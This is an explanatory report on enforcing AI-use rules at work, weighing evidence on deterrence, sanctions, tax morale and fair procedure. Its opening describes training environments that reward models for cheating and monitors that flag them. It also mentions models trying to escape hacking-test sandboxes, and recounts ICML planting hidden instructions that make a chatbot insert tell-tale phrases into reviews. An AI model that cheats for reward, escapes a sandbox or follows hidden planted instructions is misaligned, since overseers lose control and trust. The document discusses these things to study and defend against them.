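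### When nobody acts on the flags

Logging deters violations only if flagged violations lead to some response. Anthropic gave an example in August 2026, in its account of how it checks its training environments, the artificial settings in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. If an environment has a flaw that lets the model earn rewards by cheating, training can teach the model to cheat elsewhere.

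By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged the suspicious ones, and a person had to judge each flag. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of those in use and put them back only after fixing them.

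Anthropic does not say how many flags its reviewers wrongly dismissed, or why. The reviewers may have been overworked, or they may have seen so many false alarms that they stopped looking closely. Upholding a flag also delays a colleague's work, which may have discouraged them from doing it. They could have made these mistakes without breaking any rule. The flags concerned faulty software rather than staff misconduct, but flags about misconduct could be wrongly dismissed in the same way.

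Deterrence depends on the chance that a violation has consequences, which is the product of several probabilities. Suppose a firm's logs cover 60% of forbidden AI use, the detector flags half of the logged violations, reviewers uphold 40% of the correct flags, and managers act on a quarter of those. The chance is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 3%. A perfect detector would raise it to 6%. With the same detector, persuading managers to act on every flag that reviewers uphold would raise it to 12%.

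Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A lab could also have a second engineer recheck a random sample of the dismissed flags. That engineer should not belong to the team that built the environments. If reviewers dismissed 400 flags in a month, and the engineer found that 5 out of a sample of 50 had been correct, the estimate would be about 40 flawed environments still in use. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 13 to 87, but even 13 would justify a closer look.

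A flag can also trigger an immediate response. In its tests of models' hacking abilities, Anthropic now uses software that detects when a model tries to escape the sandbox, blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. A detected attempt therefore fails even if the reviewer isn't paying attention. The same approach would suit a sandbox with an open internet connection, where a false alarm wastes an hour but a missed problem could do far more harm.

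It suits staff-use rules less well, because automatically disciplining an employee over a false alarm would be unfair. Canale and Soulis designed their detector to respond more gently. It shows the employee a notice that she must acknowledge, without blocking anything or reading what she typed. Their test used artificial agents, so it doesn't show whether the notice changes what people do. The idea is still promising, because an employee learns within about an hour that her violation was detected, and a mistaken notice takes an innocent employee only a few seconds to acknowledge.

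## When do sanctions work, and when do they backfire?

Sanctions work best when people expect to get caught and the sanction follows soon afterwards. A sanction has to be unpleasant, but making it harsher often adds little. Sanctions backfire when people feel that accepting the sanction entitles them to break the rule, when they are so harsh that managers won't impose them, or when they offend staff who would have complied anyway. Most of the evidence comes from crime, day care and personal internet use at work. Two cases involving AI rules, one from the courts and one from a research conference, are more relevant but have no comparison group.

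### Certainty, speed and severity

Certainty is the chance that a violation leads to a sanction, severity is how much the sanction hurts, and speed is how soon it follows. In the deterrence inequality, certainty and severity matter equally, and speed doesn't appear.

Real offenders seem to respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, Nagin (2013) concluded that a greater police presence consistently deters crime, whereas lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. Nagin's later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, describes some of the evidence on sentences. In Florida, punishments become much heavier when an offender turns 18, but offending barely falls at that age. In California, a third conviction for a serious felony could bring 25 years or more in prison. People who already had two such convictions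 had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one, which is a small difference given how much longer their next sentence could be.

Nagin suggests that the certainty of getting caught matters more than the severity of the punishment partly because getting caught has consequences beyond the formal punishment. Friends, family and employers may think less of an offender whatever the court decides. The same reasoning applies at work. Suppose an employee would pay $300 to avoid the embarrassment of getting caught and another $200 to avoid the formal warning. Making the warning twice as severe raises the total from $500 to $700, or by 40%, while doubling the chance of getting caught doubles the expected cost. But if most of her colleagues break the same rule, getting caught may hardly embarrass her, and certainty loses much of this advantage.

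The certainty of being caught also achieves little if nothing unpleasant follows. Nagin cites a randomised trial in which people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even a short stay. He infers that lengthening a short sentence can deter people, although lengthening a long one rarely does. An employer that ignores violations has no penalty in place, so introducing a mild one could make a large difference.

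A very harsh sanction can make punishment less certain, because managers may be unwilling to impose it. If a warning costs an employee $500 and managers issue it in 80% of proven cases, the expected cost of a proven violation is $400. If dismissal costs her $20,000 but managers go through with it in only 1% of proven cases, the expected cost is $200. The harsher policy therefore deters less, and it is also unfair to the one person dismissed.

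### What studies of security rules found

Research on information-security rules is closer to AI policy, but it provides less support for putting certainty of punishment above severity. Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, in *Seeing the forest and the trees*, combined 25 studies of why employees comply with security policies. Compliance was linked much more strongly to employees' belief that they would get caught (0.41) than to the severity of the punishment they expected (0.11). These effect sizes can be read roughly as correlations.

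The gap between certainty and severity disappears in larger analyses. An expanded version published by the same three researchers in 2019 found medium-sized effects, between 0.30 and 0.50, for both, according to an *Online Appendix* listing 53 publications on deterrence and employees. Pooling 35 studies from 2003 to 2018 gives average correlations of 0.33 for the certainty of formal sanctions and 0.29 for their severity, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Severity was more closely related to malicious violations, such as stealing data (0.40), than to non-malicious ones (0.24), which include most shadow AI.

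None of these figures shows that sanctions change behaviour. Of the 25 studies that Cram and colleagues combined, 21 measured whether employees said they intended to comply and five measured whether they said they did comply, with one study counted in both groups. In the *Online Appendix*, 49 of the 53 publications relied entirely on self-reports. A conscientious employee may say that she would follow the rule and that the company would catch her if she didn't, even if the risk of being caught isn't why she would follow it.

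Some individual surveys still give reasons for caution. Silic and colleagues (2017), whose survey the *Online Appendix* lists, found that neither sanctions nor shame reduced employees' intention to use unapproved technology. Li and colleagues (2010) found that the prospect of harsh sanctions increased the intention to comply among employees with very weak personal objections to misusing the internet, but reduced it among the rest.

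Better evidence comes from monitoring data on employees at one company. *Curbing cyberloafing* (Hensel and Kacprzak, 2021) used nine months of this data on 230 employees to study cyberloafing, or personal internet use at work. A reminder that the company could punish violators had no statistically significant effect, probably because employees had got away with cyberloafing before. When the company did punish some violators, cyberloafing fell by 41% among them and by 24% among everyone else. The effect was larger among unpunished employees who worked closer to the punished ones, and it lasted until the data ended three months later.

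The 24% is the more informative figure because punished employees have often had an unusually bad month, and some would have improved anyway. There was no control group, so something else could have caused part of the fall, but that would not easily explain why the punished employees' closest colleagues changed most. For an AI policy, this suggests that staff need to learn that the company acted on a violation. The company could tell them what happened without naming the person.

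Three months is a short time, however. Jiang, Siponen and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, studied an organisation that began monitoring internet use. Cyberloafing fell at first, partly because employees worried more about sanctions. Employees also became less willing to help the organisation in ways their jobs didn't require. Four months later, monitoring no longer reduced cyberloafing, but the loss of goodwill remained.

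### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known example of a sanction that backfired is a fine for picking children up late from day care. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied 10 private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived after closing time, so a teacher had to stay late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least 10 minutes late. The other four centres had no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

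| Period | Late pickups per week, average centre with the fine | Late pickups per week, average centre without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness doubled where there was a fine and stayed high after the fine ended. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the teacher's time into a service they could buy. The fine was also cheap compared with a babysitter, who cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

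Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The contract didn't specify what would happen if parents were late, so parents may have feared that a centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expel their child. When the fine was introduced, they learned that the worst outcome was a charge of 10 shekels. This would explain why lateness rose over several weeks, as parents tested the limits. It would also explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, since removing it didn't make parents uncertain again.

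Either process could undermine an AI policy. Suppose an employee would gain $25 from using a forbidden chatbot, but guilt deters her as much as a $20 loss would, and a vague fear of serious trouble as much as another $10 loss. She complies because the deterrents outweigh the gain. Her firm then starts charging $15 for each violation in its logs. If she now thinks of the charge as settling the matter, both the guilt and the fear disappear, and she uses the chatbot because she still comes out $10 ahead. She would have complied if the firm had charged nothing, or if it had charged $30, which exceeds her gain even without guilt or fear.

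Small fines don't always have this effect. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) described the day-care situation to survey respondents and asked how they would behave. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine and to return to their original behaviour when it ended. As the researchers acknowledge, a survey is not a field experiment, and people may not foresee how a fine will affect their sense of duty.

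A French city also reduced late pickups at its day-care centres by fining parents, the opposite of the result in Haifa. The city had involved parents in designing the scheme and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. These features make a fine look less like a price, though we can't tell from one city which of them mattered.

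Charging for a violation is appropriate if the violator can pay for the harm. A lab could reasonably charge a team that exceeds its computing budget, because the money covers the extra electricity and hardware. But if an employee pastes a patient's medical records into a public chatbot, charging the employee doesn't help the patient. For a rule like that, the employer should make clear that paying a charge or accepting a warning doesn't give anyone permission to break the rule, and that repeating the violation will have worse consequences.

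### Swift, certain and modest sanctions

If certainty matters most, an organisation could immediately impose a small sanction for every violation it detects. The largest tests of this idea were in probation, where courts let offenders stay out of prison if they follow certain rules. Under ordinary probation, officers may overlook many violations before a court suddenly sends the offender to prison.

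The programme that Kleiman admired, Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), replaced this with frequent random drug tests and a few days in jail for each violation. In 2009, Angela Hawken and Kleiman reported a randomised trial with 493 people on probation. After a year, police had arrested 21% of those in HOPE for a new crime, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. HOPE participants failed 13% of their drug tests, compared with 46% in the other group.

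A larger trial did not reproduce this success. It began in 2012 in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. According to the evaluation website CrimeSolutions, one of its main aims was to test whether the programme would work outside Hawaii. The sanctions were similar, such as a few days in jail for a failed drug test or a missed appointment (Office of Justice Programs, *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage*). Researchers divided 1,504 people between HOPE and ordinary probation. *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* reports that arrests were largely similar in the two groups, as in a separate trial in Delaware. At two of the four sites, courts revoked probation more often for people in HOPE.

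The four-site trial deserves more weight because it was about three times as large as Hawaii's and covered four court systems. Hawaii's programme may have succeeded because its judge was unusually committed, or because ordinary probation there was unusually lax. If laxity was the reason, swift sanctions might still help employers that now ignore most violations, but they would help less at a firm whose managers already deal with problems sensibly.

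Arrests for new crimes also differ somewhat from the outcome an employer cares about. HOPE punished people for breaking the rules of probation in the hope that they would commit fewer crimes. A firm that punishes people for pasting customer data into chatbots mainly wants them to stop doing that. The trial is therefore better evidence against expecting sanctions to improve conduct more widely, such as by making people handle data more carefully in general, than against expecting them to stop the punished behavior.

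The extra revocations are also a reason for caution about better monitoring. A system that detects every violation will record more of them, even if people behave no worse. If a firm dismisses people after three recorded violations, it could lose staff through better detection alone. It should therefore reconsider its penalties for repeated violations before it improves its monitoring.

Swift punishment was part of the HOPE package, so neither trial can isolate its effect. Nagin notes that theory is ambiguous about whether speed deters, because people may prefer to get an unpleasant punishment over with. In the pooled security surveys, speed was less strongly related to compliance (0.22) than certainty was, but only four studies measured it. Employers have a more practical reason to act quickly, because an employee who hears about her leak the same day can still help contain it and won't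 spend six months repeating it in the belief that nobody minds.

### From advice to dismissal

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators should usually begin with persuasion. If a company doesn't respond, the regulator moves to warnings, then to penalties, and finally to withdrawing the company's licence. Once the company cooperates, the regulator becomes lenient again. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom, with persuasion. The severe sanctions at the top are largely there to make companies take that persuasion seriously.

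They had companies in mind, but employers can use the same approach with staff. An AI policy might have these four steps:

| Response | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Advice, with a link to the approved tool | An employee pastes an internal memo into an unapproved chatbot |
| Written warning | She does it again after receiving the advice |
| Loss of access to certain data or systems for three months | She continues after the warning, or knowingly pastes in customer data |
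| Dismissal | She continues after losing access, or deliberately hides a serious leak |

Starting with advice and escalating to harsher sanctions suits a rule that many people break for different reasons. Some don't know about the rule and need only advice. Others disagree with it or are short of time, and a conversation may reveal a problem that the employer can fix. A few will keep breaking it as long as they benefit from it, and only they reach the harsher steps. Starting with advice also avoids offending conscientious employees, who reacted badly to harsh sanctions in the survey by Li and colleagues.

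Software can give advice. A study of web-filter records by Glassman and colleagues (2015), also in the *Online Appendix*, compared three ways of limiting personal internet use at work. Asking employees to confirm that they wanted to open a page reduced personal use more than blocking pages or setting a quota did. This suggests that the notice Canale and Soulis built into their detector might work, though employees may learn to click through it.

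Graduated sanctions depend heavily on detection. If a firm catches one violation in 50, an employee who uses a forbidden chatbot once a week gets friendly reminders about a year apart and takes about four years to reach the fourth step, by which time she may well have left. If the firm caught half of her violations, she would reach it in about eight weeks.

The firm also has to record the advice a manager gives after a violation, or the next manager will treat a second violation as the first. But a note in a personnel file makes the advice feel like a punishment. One compromise is to delete the note after 12 months without another violation, which also gives people a reason to improve.

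The most severe sanction has to be credible, and for some staff it may not be. If a lab would never dismiss its best researcher, it has fewer sanctions to use against her than against everyone else, and her colleagues will probably notice. Suspending her access to the most powerful models for a month may be a more credible threat, because the lab could do it without losing her.

Some violations are too dangerous for the lab to respond gently at first. An engineer who knowingly connects a test sandbox to the internet to save time should face more than advice. But the lab should reserve the harsher steps for people who knew what they were doing, because severely punishing honest mistakes mostly teaches people to hide them.

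### Courts and invented citations

Courts have been punishing careless use of AI for more than three years. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, was widely reported, and many other lawyers have been sanctioned since, but the number of cases kept rising. A database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 100 cases worldwide in May 2025 and several hundred by the end of the year.

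Some judges have concluded that the sanctions are too weak. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), Judge Anna Manasco of Alabama reasoned that there would be fewer cases if fines and public embarrassment were effective deterrents. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

The rising number of court cases over invented citations doesn't prove that sanctions fail, because it also depends on how many people use AI and how many false citations the courts notice. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 documents written with AI in one year, 0.4% of them contain an invented citation, and courts catch a quarter of those, which makes 100 cases. The next year, lawyers file 400,000 such documents, only 0.2% contain an invented citation, and courts catch half. There are now 400 cases, although the share of documents with an invented citation has halved.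 Sanctions may themselves have raised the count, since publicity encourages judges and opposing lawyers to check citations. Many of the cases also involve people who represent themselves and have no law licence to lose.

A court could check every citation in a random sample of filings each year to find out whether lawyers are becoming more careful. An employer should also be cautious about drawing conclusions from changes in its own count of AI violations, especially in a year when it has introduced a new tool or better logs.

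Judge Manasco may still have been right to go beyond fines. A lawyer who files an invented citation usually believes it is real, so a sanction can only affect whether she checks. Suppose that checking a document takes 100 minutes, worth $500 of her time, and that there is a 2% chance it contains an invented citation, which the other side would almost certainly find. A $5,000 fine then has an expected cost of $100, far less than the $500 cost of checking. A sanction that costs her $50,000 in lost work and reputation has an expected cost of $1,000, which is enough to make checking worthwhile. Severity matters here because detection is already close to certain. But if software cut the checking time to 10 minutes, worth $50, even the $5,000 fine would be enough.

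### A conference that enforced its AI rules

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) provides a rare example of an organisation catching and punishing AI researchers who broke a rule about AI use. Researchers who submit papers to the conference often have to review other people's. For the 2026 conference, the organisers assigned reviewers to one of two policies (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). One banned large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and the other allowed them for limited purposes. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. ICML's *LLM Policy* warned that the conference could reject a reviewer's own papers for a violation.

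To detect violations, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper that human readers wouldn't see. It told any AI model to include two phrases in its review, chosen at random from a list of 170,000. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and copied its answer would probably include both phrases without noticing. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. A person also checked every flagged review, and the organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

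The organisers found 795 violations by 506 reviewers. The conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because a reviewer responsible for the paper had broken the ban. It deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers because more than half of their reviews were violations. The response was fast enough to affect the same year's conference, but it also made more work for the organisers, who had to help find replacement reviewers.

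The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the rate among those under the ban was higher. Some violations probably also went undetected, because anyone who rewrote the chatbot's answer could have avoided detection, and the detection method was publicly known for almost the whole review period.

These people had agreed to the rule and risked losing their own papers, yet hundreds of them broke it in the way that was easiest to detect. The most likely explanation is that they didn't expect anyone to check, which fits the finding that severe threats do little to deter people who don't expect to be caught. But the case doesn't show that the threat failed, because nobody knows how many more would have used AI without it.

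The effect of the punishments will show only in later years, and a fall in detected violations would be hard to interpret because reviewers might have stopped using AI or might have learned to remove the hidden instruction. The organisers could get a clearer answer by reminding a randomly chosen half of the reviewers about the 497 rejections and comparing the two halves. They would need a new detection method that reviewers didn't know about, since reminding reviewers of the old one would also teach them how to avoid it.

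## Do fairness and legitimacy raise compliance?

Fairness and legitimacy probably raise compliance, but the clearest evidence comes from cases where an authority lost them. Tax offices have usually gained little from writing to people about fairness or duty, and less than they gained from threats. But a British tax that many people thought unfair damaged compliance for about a decade. The workplace evidence is mostly from surveys, and none of it comes from an experiment on AI rules.

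### Five sources of tax morale

Luttmer and Singhal divide tax morale into five channels, which can overlap. The workplace examples in the table are invented.

| Channel | Why someone pays tax | Why someone follows an AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | Cheating would make her feel guilty | An engineer checks a sandbox because she would feel responsible if a model escaped |
| Reciprocity | The state treats her fairly and provides good services | An analyst uses only the approved chatbot because her employer took the trouble to provide a good one |
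| Peer effects and social influences | Her neighbours pay, or would think less of her if she didn't | A recruiter stops pasting CVs into a public chatbot after a colleague objects |
| Culture | She grew up where people pay their taxes | An engineer keeps the careful habits of the lab that trained her |
| Mistakes and biases | She overestimates the chance of an audit | An employee wrongly thinks that someone reads all her prompts |

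An employer should want to know why employees comply, because some reasons are more fragile than others. Luttmer and Singhal cite an American study in which people estimated the chance of getting caught at about ten times the actual audit rate. (The comparison exaggerates their error, since the tax office audits suspicious returns more often than honest ones.) An employee who complies because she overestimates the chance of getting caught may stop when a friend in the security team tells her how few prompts anyone reads, while a colleague who complies out of duty will probably continue.

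One study examined the link between culture and tax evasion using more than 25,000 audits of foreign-owned companies in the United States. An average-sized firm with an owner from a country as corrupt as Nigeria evaded more than a similar firm with an owner from a country as corrupt as Sweden, and the difference was 8% of the tax due. All these firms faced the same tax office, so differences in enforcement are an unlikely explanation. AI labs often hire from one another, so a new engineer may bring her old employer's attitude toward safety checks.

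### What a letter can do

*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) combined the results of dozens of experiments in which tax authorities sent different messages to randomly chosen people. In the 44 papers that report how many people complied without any message, the average was about 25%. This rate is low partly because many of the experiments targeted people who were already late.

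A simple reminder raised the share who complied by 2.7 percentage points, to about 28%. Adding a message without a threat raised it by another 1.4 points. About two thirds of the results behind that figure came from appeals to morale, such as a line about public services or about how many others pay. Adding a warning about audits or penalties to the reminder instead raised compliance by 3.2 points, to about 31%. Antinyan and Asatryan also found signs that researchers report their successes selectively, so the true effects may be smaller.

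Antinyan and Asatryan suggest that a letter may be better at changing what people believe about audits than what they believe about the state, so the letter experiments don't show that duty matters less than fear. A taxpayer learns something new when she reads that she may be audited, but she already knows that taxes pay for schools and has a lifetime's experience of how good the schools are. In a Peruvian experiment that Luttmer and Singhal describe, a message about how many neighbours paid didn't noticeably change what people thought their neighbours did, so it couldn't show whether neighbours' behaviour affects compliance.

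A moral appeal can also fail because the people who care about duty already pay. Imagine a town where 30 in every 100 people always pay because they think they should, and the other 70 pay only when threatened. A moral appeal would change nobody's behaviour there, even though duty is the only reason anyone pays when there is no threat.

Telling people what others do has sometimes raised compliance. In *The Behavioralist As Tax Collector*, Hallsworth, List and colleagues (2017) studied 101,471 people in the United Kingdom who had declared their income but missed the tax payment deadline. Everyone got a reminder, and some reminders contained an extra message. Compared with the plain reminder, adding "Nine out of ten people pay their tax on time" raised the share who paid within 23 days by 1.3 percentage points. The increase was 2.1 points when the message specified people in the UK, and 5.1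 points when it also said that the recipient was in the small minority who hadn't yet paid.

These people had already admitted what they owed, so the experiment shows that a norm message can make people pay sooner. It doesn't show that the message makes them more honest. The most effective line may also have worked partly as a threat, since participants in a follow-up laboratory study found it more threatening than the version that only mentioned the UK. In *What motivates people to pay their taxes?*, Floyd, Hallsworth and colleagues later found that messages about the tax collector's monitoring and enforcement were the main drivers of compliance.

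Messages about norms can also reduce compliance. J-PAL's *Improving tax compliance through reminder messages for taxpayers*, a review of 37 studies, reports that this happened in Belgium and in one British experiment, where the message said that over 95% of residents paid their council tax. But in Australia, Guatemala and Peru, adding a line about norms, social pressure or fairness to a threat worked better than the threat alone.

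An employer whose staff mostly break its AI policy can't truthfully tell them that nine out of ten people follow it. Publishing the real figure could lead to more violations, because employees who thought they were unusual in breaking the policy would learn that they weren't. The employer may still be able to say truthfully that most staff avoid the most serious violations. In PagerDuty's survey, for example, 34% of respondents had entered customer data into a public AI tool. A firm with a similar figure could tell its staff that most of their colleagues have never done this.

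### Paying when nobody checks

Compliance with a rule that nobody enforces is a better measure of duty. In *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014) studied such a rule in Bavaria. Members of the Protestant church in a large metropolitan area there owe it a local tax of between €5 and €100 a year. The tax is legally required, but the church had never checked payments against income tax returns, though it could have. About 20% of members paid at least what they owed, and most of the rest paid nothing.

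Few of the 20% seem to have complied because they wrongly expected an audit. When the church told some randomly chosen members that there would be no checks, compliance barely changed. Many people also paid exactly what they owed, which suggests a sense of duty to obey the law, since someone who only wanted to support the parish could have given any sum.

The church then told other members they might be audited. People who had been evading paid more, while payments from people who had been paying in full or giving extra didn't change significantly. The published version of the study, *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance* (2016), concludes that deterrence did not crowd out intrinsic motivation. This is encouraging for employers that want to introduce checks without alienating conscientious staff. But a letter about a small annual tax is much less intrusive than software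 that logs someone's typing all day, so the result doesn't rule out the loss of goodwill that some studies of workplace monitoring have found.

Rewards had mixed effects. The church offered some members a chance to have their names printed in a local newspaper if they paid in full. Past evaders responded by paying even less, while people who had been giving extra appeared to give more. Dwenger and colleagues suggest that a reward draws attention to the voluntary side of the payment and away from the legal duty. Prizes for following a firm's AI policy could likewise give staff the impression that the policy is optional.

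The church tax's 20% compliance rate is a poor guide to how many employees would follow an unenforced AI rule. It could be too high, since some members presumably paid because they valued the church, and few people feel that way about an IT department. It could also be too low, since the complete lack of enforcement may have suggested that the church didn't much care about the tax.

### The poll tax

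The poll tax shows that people may stop paying a tax when they no longer think it is fair. In 1990, Margaret Thatcher's government replaced a local tax on property with one that charged nearly every adult in an area the same amount, whether rich or poor. Many people refused to pay and some rioted. After three years the government gave up and went back to taxing property.

Besley, Jensen and Persson (2019), in *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, compared the tax owed with the tax collected in 346 councils in England and Wales from 1980 to 2009. On average, 2.8% went unpaid before the poll tax, between 10% and 15% under it, and still 6.3% in the first two years after its abolition. Councils with the most evasion under the poll tax continued to have more than the others for about ten years, although the two groups had looked alike in the 1980s. Besley and his co-authors put the total loss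 at about £5 billion in 2009 prices, half of it after the poll tax was abolished.

They argue that evasion lasted because it had become normal. If many of your neighbours don't pay, not paying hurts your reputation less. They also considered whether some councils were just bad at collecting money, but unpaid business taxes, which the same councils collected, didn't follow the same pattern.

That test is convincing about the councils but less convincing about the households. People who refused to pay the poll tax may have learned how slowly councils pursue debts, which businesses would not have learned. Some of the lasting damage could therefore have come from less fear of enforcement rather than a change in norms.

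Enforcement was also less effective where evasion had become common. *Norms of tax compliance* (2015), a summary of an earlier version of the research, reports that councils run by a single party enforced taxes more forcefully than coalitions did. The same increase in enforcement reduced evasion less in councils where many people had refused to pay the poll tax. This fits deterrence theory's prediction that a widely broken rule is hard to restore.

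A firm could do itself similar damage with a bad AI policy. Suppose it bans all chatbots, most staff ignore the ban, and a year later it replaces the ban with a sensible rule about customer data. Staff who have got used to ignoring AI rules may ignore the new one too. The harm would probably fade faster than it did in Britain, because people change jobs more often than they move to another council area. Even so, delaying the policy by a month to ask staff about a draft would be a small loss compared with a year in which they learn to ignore it.

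### How trust and enforcement affect each other

*Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance* (Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl, 2008) sets out the "slippery slope" framework, in which compliance depends on power and trust. Power is people's belief that the authority can detect and punish evasion, and it produces enforced compliance. Trust is their belief that the authority works for the common good, and it produces voluntary compliance. In this framework, each matters most when the other is low and adds nothing when the other is at its maximum.

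A tax authority's power and taxpayers' trust in it can support each other. Honest taxpayers like to see cheats caught, so effective enforcement can increase their trust. People who trust the authority are also more willing to help it, which makes it more powerful.

But they can also undermine each other. Suppose a firm's staff have stopped trusting the security team. They take a routine review of chatbot logs as an accusation, so they move their AI use to their phones. The team notices the drop in logged use and asks to inspect the phones, which convinces staff that they were right not to trust it. Kirchler and his co-authors think an upward spiral is also possible but harder to achieve, because trust is easier to lose than to gain.

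The framework's weakness is that more auditing can either raise or lower trust, so almost any result will fit unless someone says in advance which to expect. Kirchler and colleagues do expect trust to fall when audits are very frequent or inquisitorial, and when the authority fines people for honest mistakes about unclear rules. They also think very low fines can reduce trust, because honest people conclude that the authority can't control the cheats.

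Researchers have tested the basic claim by describing authorities that differ in how trusted and powerful they are, then asking people how they would behave. *Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations* (Batrancea, Nichita, Olsen and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest such experiment, with 14,509 participants. Both trust and power increased the tax people said they would pay. The two also partly substituted for each other, so trust added less when the authority was already powerful.

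If the same is true at work, legitimacy is most valuable where an employer can't check. A lab needs its engineers' trust if it wants them to do a sandbox check carefully, just as a bank needs its staff's trust to keep customer data off their personal phones. However, the participants only said what they would do in a hypothetical tax scenario, where promising to pay didn't require them to give up any money.

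### Fair procedure at work

People judge an authority partly by whether it gives them a say, listens to them, treats everyone alike, and explains its decisions. Psychologists call this procedural fairness, as distinct from the fairness of the outcome. An employee may resent a mild warning sent by automatic email more than a harsh one given after someone heard her side.

Tom Tyler and Steven Blader published the best-known study of procedural fairness and workplace rules in 2005, using two surveys of American employees, one covering corporate bankers. Employees were more likely to follow the rules if they considered them legitimate and consistent with their own values. These beliefs were more closely related to rule-following than the threat of sanctions was, and were more common among people who thought their company's procedures were fair.

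Because these were surveys, they can't show that fair procedures caused the compliance. Employees who follow the rules give their managers little reason to treat them badly, so they may see more fairness. Conscientious people may also be more likely both to follow rules and to think well of their employers. Kogler, Muehlbacher and Kirchler (2015), in *Testing the “slippery slope framework” among self-employed taxpayers*, found that perceptions of fair procedures and fair outcomes predicted voluntary compliance among 476 people, but the same caution applies.

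Experiments give some support to the causal claim. Luttmer and Singhal cite laboratory studies in which students evaded less of a pretend tax when they felt they had an active part in the decision-making and when the money went to an organisation they supported. The experiment at the American fundraising company found a link between cheating and seeing the employer as unfair, but this is only suggestive because the experiment varied the monitoring and not the employees' opinions.

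An employer can make its procedures fairer with little effort, which is a good reason to do so even on this evidence. It can publish the reason for each AI rule, let the people who must follow it comment on a draft, and hear an employee's explanation before treating a flag in the logs as a violation. Hearing the explanation would protect innocent people from false alarms even if it didn't improve morale. A lab can let its engineers help decide how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, but it shouldn't let them vote on whether to test it.

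### Leaders who seem exempt

Staff are unlikely to think a rule is fair if their bosses don't have to follow it. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of office workers believed their company had different AI rules for leaders or applied the rules to them differently. Among senior leaders, 78% agreed, compared with 85% of mid-level and junior staff, so the belief did not just reflect resentment among subordinates.

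The question measures a belief rather than actual exemptions, and "different" need not mean easier, since executives who handle merger plans may face stricter rules than everyone else. But other surveys, including the Cybernews one, suggest that many leaders don't always follow the rules. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Teramind in which 69% of top executives put speed before security when using AI, compared with 37% of staff. That comparison is less reliable, because the article says Teramind surveyed 300 security leaders and doesn't explain where the staff figure came from.

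PagerDuty suggests that inconsistent treatment may be one reason workers feel justified in breaking the rules, but its data support this only weakly. At companies with at least 1,500 employees, a larger share of people believed there was a double standard, and a larger share had used forbidden tools (72%, compared with 60% at smaller companies). Large companies differ from small ones in many other ways that could explain the higher use, such as how slowly they approve new software.

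The workplace inequality shows how a double standard could make a rule harder to enforce. Suppose an employee would gain $25 from using a forbidden chatbot. She has a 2% chance of a $500 sanction, which is an expected cost of $10, and her sense of obligation deters her as much as losing another $18 would. The total of $28 exceeds her gain, so she doesn't use it. Then she sees her director using the same chatbot in a meeting, and the value of her sense of obligation falls to $10. The total is now $20, so she starts using it. To stop her by enforcement alone, the firm would have to raise the detection probability above 3%, an increase of more than half, and it would be easier to stop the director from using the chatbot.

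Nobody has measured how much a leader's example changes employees' sense of obligation. A firm with many branches could find out by auditing the AI use of a random half of its branch managers, telling their staff about the audits, and later surveying staff at every branch anonymously about their own violations.

Some exemptions are reasonable. For example, a security researcher may need to test unapproved tools. The firm should publish the exemption and the reason for it, so that staff don't have to guess why the rule doesn't apply to her. If the firm has no reason it would be willing to publish, it probably shouldn't grant the exemption.

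### When a lab rewrites its own commitments

Anthropic changed the rules that bind the company itself in February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if it couldn't provide those safeguards. The new version dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts some of the most demanding safeguards in the second category.

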